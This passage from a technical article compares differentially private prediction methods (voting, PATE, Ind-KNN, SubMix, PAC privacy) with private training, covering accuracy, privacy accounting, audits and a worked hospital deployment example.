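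Gaussian noise would not have made the vote more accurate on CIFAR-10 either. At ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and B = 10, even if all 16 networks agreed on the right label, the vote would return it about 33% of the time, no more often than under the published rule.

Other ways of combining models might do better when the models disagree. Dwork and Feldman warned that a majority vote can reduce accuracy in that case. For yes-or-no questions, they proposed averaging the models' answers, adding noise to the average and answering "yes" with the resulting probability. Van der Maaten and Hannun did not test this rule.

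The privacy analysis of private prediction may also overstate what predictions reveal. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) attacked four private prediction methods to measure how much they leak, and found room to improve their privacy analysis. A tighter analysis would allow less noise for the same guarantee. This could help the vote on CIFAR-10, where noise overwhelms the votes of 16 networks after a few predictions. It could help little on MNIST with δ = 10⁻⁵, where private training kept up with the vote even when the vote had almost no noise.

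Van der Maaten and Hannun ignored the privacy loss from cross-validation, and this omission favours private training. Choosing λ or a clip value on private data reveals something about that data. The three private training methods relied on this tuning, whereas the vote mostly ran with a fixed number of models and no regularisation parameter. If an owner trains ten private models with different settings, each at ε = 1, and picks the best, plain addition gives a total privacy loss of up to 10. The owner could avoid this loss by tuning on similar public data, but the published accuracies come from settings chosen on the private data.

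## Later methods and the choice for deployment

Van der Maaten and Hannun suspected that private training outperformed private prediction mainly because their accounting for private prediction was too pessimistic. It counts the worst-case privacy loss for every prediction, even when one training example could hardly have changed that prediction. They suggested accounting like that of PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a voting method that counts less privacy loss when the models agree. Better accounting could not have changed the MNIST result at B = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, because noise hardly mattered there. But it has since made private prediction competitive for hundreds or even thousands of queries under some conditions.

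### Charging less for easy queries

PATE uses the same kind of ensemble as subsample-and-aggregate, but it adds noise to each class's vote count and returns the class with the highest noisy count. An answer uses less of the privacy budget when the models agree, and the randomised vote shows why. With 256 models, two classes and β = 0.1, if the models split evenly, switching one vote moves the probability of an answer from 50% to 55%. If they are unanimous, switching one vote raises the other class's probability from about 8 in a trillion to 9 in a trillion. That is a larger relative increase, but the outcome is so rare that a tiny δ covers it.

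The privacy loss now depends on the private data, so its running total can itself leak information. An owner who wants to publish the total must randomise it too, as Chadha and colleagues explain. This dependence also makes it hard for the owner to promise a number of answers in advance, as Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues point out in their 2026 work on PAC privacy. Someone who asks only contentious questions will exhaust the budget much sooner than an ordinary user.

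In theory, the reduction in privacy loss can be very large. For yes-or-no questions, Yan compares the share of "yes" votes with two noisy thresholds, at 3/8 and 5/8. Each time the share falls between them, the privacy loss grows by a fixed amount, and the clear votes before that add nothing. The algorithm answers a contentious query with a coin toss, then discards every rule that disagrees with the coin. If the queries are fixed in advance and the class has VC dimension d, its rules can label B queries in at most about Bᵈ ways. Each coin toss has at least an even chance of eliminating half of the remaining labellings. After about d log B contentious queries, the surviving rules all agree, so the privacy loss stops growing. The square-root growth in the 2020 paper is therefore not inherent to private prediction, although Yan's bound is too loose to help at realistic query volumes.

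A more practical approach gives every training example its own privacy budget. Yuqing Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) call their version Ind-KNN in *“Private Prediction Strikes Back!” Private Kernelized Nearest Neighbors with Individual Rényi Filter*. A public pretrained model first turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called features. For each query, Ind-KNN selects the training examples whose similarity to the query exceeds a fixed threshold, then takes a noisy vote among them, weighted by similarity.

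In Ind-KNN, each query uses privacy budget only from the selected examples. This would not work if the method took the k nearest examples, because whether one example is in the top k depends on all the others. The budget each example uses for the label also falls as the number of neighbours rises, so an example with 400 neighbours uses a quarter of what it would with 100. Ind-KNN drops an example once its budget runs out. The privacy guarantee therefore holds for any number of queries, but accuracy declines as examples are dropped.

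On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, Ind-KNN was more accurate than private training for fewer than 2,000 queries. It could answer another 1,000 without losing accuracy by using its earlier answers as extra training examples, which adds no privacy loss. In a run of 2,000 queries with a guarantee of ε = 2, half of the training examples had a privacy loss of at most 1.2. This supports van der Maaten and Hannun's suspicion that assigning every example the same privacy loss overstates the loss for most of them.

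In *SUBMIX*, Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) applied private prediction to text. They divided a private corpus into parts and fine-tuned two copies of the public language model GPT-2 on each part, with each copy learning from different users. SubMix gives the private models more weight when the two copies predict similar next words, because the prediction then probably does not depend on any one person's text. When the predictions differ, it mixes in more of the public model. SubMix then draws the next token, a word or piece of a word, at random from the mixture. Because this sampling is already random, the method adds no further noise.

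The methods were compared by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, public GPT-2 scored 37.5, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 20.0. SubMix reached 26.9 over 1,024 predictions at a stated ε of 2. That is 61% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, less than the "nearly 75%" in the paper's introduction. At the same stated ε, DP-SGD and two voting methods did not improve on the public model, and the voting methods failed to do so even for a single prediction. However, 1,024 predictions cover only two of the test's 512-token passages. SubMix still beat the public model at 10,240 predictions, or twenty passages.

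### Different guarantees behind similar numbers

SubMix's ε of 2 is defined differently from the ε in the 2020 experiments. Ginart and colleagues report Rényi divergence of order 2, which limits an average of the squared probability ratio instead of the ratio itself. Their formula for converting it to ordinary differential privacy adds ln(1/δ), which gives ε = 13.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

SubMix's notion of privacy, called operational privacy, also differs from user-level differential privacy in the datasets it compares. User-level differential privacy compares the data with and without one user, while operational privacy compares the ensemble with and without one of its parts, which holds the text of many users. Removing a part deletes its models, whereas removing one user leaves slightly different models in place. Neither guarantee is strictly stronger, and converting one into the other involves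 some loss. SubMix may also stop using the private models early if queries are sensitive, and the timing of that stop reveals a little more information. In the comparison, DP-SGD had to meet the user-level definition, so the two methods did not provide the same protection.

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy departs further from differential privacy. Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues start from a pool of records, such as the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They draw 128 random subsets so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, train a model on each subset and secretly choose one model to answer queries. For each query, they compare the labels from all 128 models and add noise based on how much the labels vary and on what an attacker could have inferred so far about the secret choice. They measure privacy loss as the mutual information between the answers and the secret choice, and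 the losses from successive answers add up.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.79% with a very small privacy loss per query. After a million such queries, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether an image was in the chosen subset can guess correctly at most 51.08% of the time. Differential privacy gives the same bound at about ε = 0.04.

The two guarantees still differ. Differential privacy assumes nothing about how the data arose, whereas the PAC bound is an average over the random choice of subset from one particular pool and assumes that an attacker learns about that choice only from the answers. The bound limits what the answers reveal about which half of the pool trained the chosen model, but not what they reveal about who is in the pool, because the theorem assumes that the attacker already knows this. If the pool consists of a hospital's cancer patients, membership in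 the pool itself needs protection.

The average accuracy also doesn't show that the noise affects only cases where the models disagree, which in medicine are the cases where a doctor most needs help. The method adds no noise when all 128 models agree. If one model dissents, the noise formula at the smallest budget gives a standard deviation of more than 5,000, while the labels differ by about 1, so the answer is effectively a random choice between the two proposed labels. Accuracy fell only from 87.90% to 87.79% when the privacy budget per query shrank by a factor of 65,536 because the answers in disputed cases were already close to random.

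Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues compared their PAC privacy method with DP-SGD and the differentially private vote at equal bounds on membership inference. The vote's accuracy fell to chance. For DP-SGD without public images, they cite a best accuracy of 72.32% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 43.33% at ε = 3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. PAC privacy reached 87.79% and 56.11%. The comparison helps an owner who cares only about membership inference and can accept the assumptions, but it does not show that private prediction has overtaken private training under differential privacy.

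### How public data changed the comparison

Private training has also improved greatly since 2020, when the best private model on CIFAR-10 reached at most 61% accuracy at ε = 5. The cited 72.32% came at a much stricter ε of 1. Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues also report that DP-SGD reached 94.7% at ε = 1 with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The same kind of network reaches 97.37% without privacy.

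Ind-KNN also relies on public pretraining. Its best features came from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million public images. Yuqing Zhu and colleagues compared it with a linear classifier that they trained privately on the same features, and repeated the comparison with two weaker sets of features. The accuracies over 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries were:

| Public features | Private training, ε = 0.5 | Ind-KNN, ε = 0.5 | Private training, ε = 2 | Ind-KNN, ε = 2 |
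|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 79.4% | 88.4% | 82.8% |
| SimCLRv2 | 89.7% | 82.4% | 90.2% | 86.3% |
| Vision transformer | 95.0% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.4% |

Ind-KNN did better only with the strongest features and the smaller ε, and only by 0.2 percentage points. With ResNet-50 features it trailed by about five points even without privacy. Nearest-neighbour methods need features that already place similar cases close together, while a linear classifier can learn which features matter. The result for 2,000 queries may therefore not hold for an owner whose data look unlike the public images.

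Ind-KNN has a clearer advantage when the data change. It can remove a person's data by deleting the record, whereas a privately trained model must be retrained, and every run on the same data adds to the privacy loss. Yuqing Zhu and colleagues simulated 2,000 queries with retraining after every 100, and tuned each method to 96% accuracy. Private training needed a total ε of 6.2, compared with 2.0 for Ind-KNN. Without retraining, private training needed only 1.5. The two methods needed the same ε at about six retrainings, so an owner who can process deletion requests in batches may still prefer private training.

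### What attacks recover

All these figures are upper limits on leakage. Chadha and colleagues looked for lower limits by attacking PATE, two related methods called CaPC and PromptPATE, and an earlier nearest-neighbour method called Private-kNN. They built pairs of datasets that differed in one example, ran each method on both, and measured how reliably an attacker could use the answers to tell the two datasets apart.

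In the strongest attack by Chadha and colleagues, the attacker planted an example designed to sway the models and then repeated one query many times. Leakage was much lower when the attacker could not choose the queries, and higher for methods that were easier to poison. The researchers also calculated the exact leakage for the vote counts that their attacks produced. It was below the limit given by PATE's accounting, so that accounting is still somewhat pessimistic, even though it gives a lower limit when the models agree.

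An operator can weaken the repeated-query attack by storing each answer and returning it whenever the query recurs. A repeated answer reveals nothing new, but slightly altered queries would bypass this defence.

Attacks on the newer methods also recovered less than the bounds permit. Against PAC privacy at the budget meant for a million queries, the best membership test did no better than chance. When the privacy loss per query was about a million times larger, the test identified every member after 600,000 queries. Ginart and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on secret number codes, which the unprotected model reproduced at least 90% of the time. SubMix prevented this even at ε = 100. Such tests can expose a weak system, but passing them does not prove that a system is strong, because a better attack may exist.

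### When the budget runs out

A service that has used up its privacy budget can shut down or continue with a model that was never trained on the private data, as SubMix does with public GPT-2. Ind-KNN exhausts its budget gradually, as its examples drop out. Resetting the budget every month does not solve the problem, because twelve monthly budgets of ε = 1 can add up to a yearly privacy loss of ε = 12 if the records stay the same.

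With private prediction, unlike private training, privacy losses can add up when users share their answers. Suppose a service gives each of 20 users a separate privacy budget of 1. If they pool their answers, the total privacy loss may reach 20. Yuqing Zhu and colleagues note that separate budgets make sense if users keep their results to themselves, as Harvard's Privacy Tools project assumed. A hospital might enforce this by contract among a few research groups, but a public website cannot, because one person can open many accounts.

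The owner can avoid the limit altogether by using the privacy budget to label training data. The private models label a fixed set of public examples, and the owner trains a new "student" model on those labels to answer all later queries. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the student has the same guarantee, and the owner may even publish its weights. This was the original purpose of PATE. It also prevents attackers from choosing the queries that the private models answer, a choice that mattered a great deal in the audit.

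Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues tried this with PAC privacy and 210,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures. Only 59% of the private labels were right, because these pictures differ from CIFAR-10. But the owner knows how much noise went into each label and can keep only the labels that the noise is unlikely to have changed. This filter kept 40% of the labels, and more than 95% of those were right. The student reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the private predictions. With only 5,000 pictures, it reached 64%. Private training with labelled ImageNet data was still more accurate, at 94.7%, and satisfied differential privacy, but its bound on membership inference was looser.

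A student model trained on private predictions is, in effect, a privately trained model. Its success shows that private prediction can be a useful step in training, but not that it can support a busy service.

### Choosing a method

The number of queries is the first thing to settle, but it does not always decide the matter:

| Situation | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited queries, or published weights | Private training | One guarantee covers everything |
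| Tens or hundreds of queries in total | A vote or Ind-KNN, compared with private training | The noise may be small enough |
| Frequent updates or deletion requests | Ind-KNN or a vote | Changes do not require a full private training run |
| Decision trees or other black-box models | A vote | It needs only the models' labels |
| Strong public features | A privately trained linear classifier | It is accurate even at ε = 0.5 |
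| Plenty of similar unlabelled public data | A student model | It can answer without limit |
| Little computing power for each query | Private training | One ordinary model answers |

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. DP-SGD's separate gradients make training slow, but afterwards the model runs like any other. PAC privacy, like the vote, runs many models for each query, 128 in these experiments. SubMix needs about eight times the computation and storage of a single language model. In the CIFAR-10 test with 2,000 queries, Ind-KNN took 0.25 seconds per query, while private training took 0.008, including the training time. A faster search cut Ind-KNN's time to 0.04 seconds but raised the ε needed for the same accuracy from 2.0 to 3.2.

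A hospital might have 20,000 scans, one per patient, and want a yes-or-no classifier at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If a research partner will send 50 queries in total, the hospital could train 200 models on 100 scans each. Under the square-root formula for the randomised vote, the ensemble returns the majority's answer 99.5% of the time when the models are unanimous and 96% of the time when they split 160 to 40. Noise is then a minor problem, and the choice depends on whether a model can learn the task from 100 scans.

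They might with good public features. The hospital should test the vote against a privately trained linear classifier, using labelled scans from outside its private data so that the comparison causes no privacy loss. If the two are about equally accurate, private training is the simpler choice, since the partner may later want more than fifty answers. The vote becomes more attractive if patients are likely to withdraw their scans, because the hospital would have to retrain only one small model for each withdrawal.

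Suppose the classifier has to answer 10,000 queries a day. If the privacy budget must last one day, the classifier returns the right answer only 59% of the time when all 200 models agree. If the budget must last a year, that falls to 50.5%, barely better than chance. Restoring the 99.5% for a full year would take about 54,000 models, more than the hospital has scans. Ind-KNN beat private training on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 queries, but the classifier would receive that many in under five hours. PAC privacy could keep answering for years, but it would not hide who is in the hospital's pool of patients, and its answers would be almost random for scans on which the models disagree.

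The hospital should therefore train privately, starting from public features if suitable ones exist. If it has many unlabelled public scans, a student model is also worth testing. The plain vote would label these scans poorly, because at 1,000 labels even a unanimous ensemble would be right only 77% of the time. The hospital would need PATE's privacy accounting, which assigns a smaller privacy loss to scans on which the models agree.
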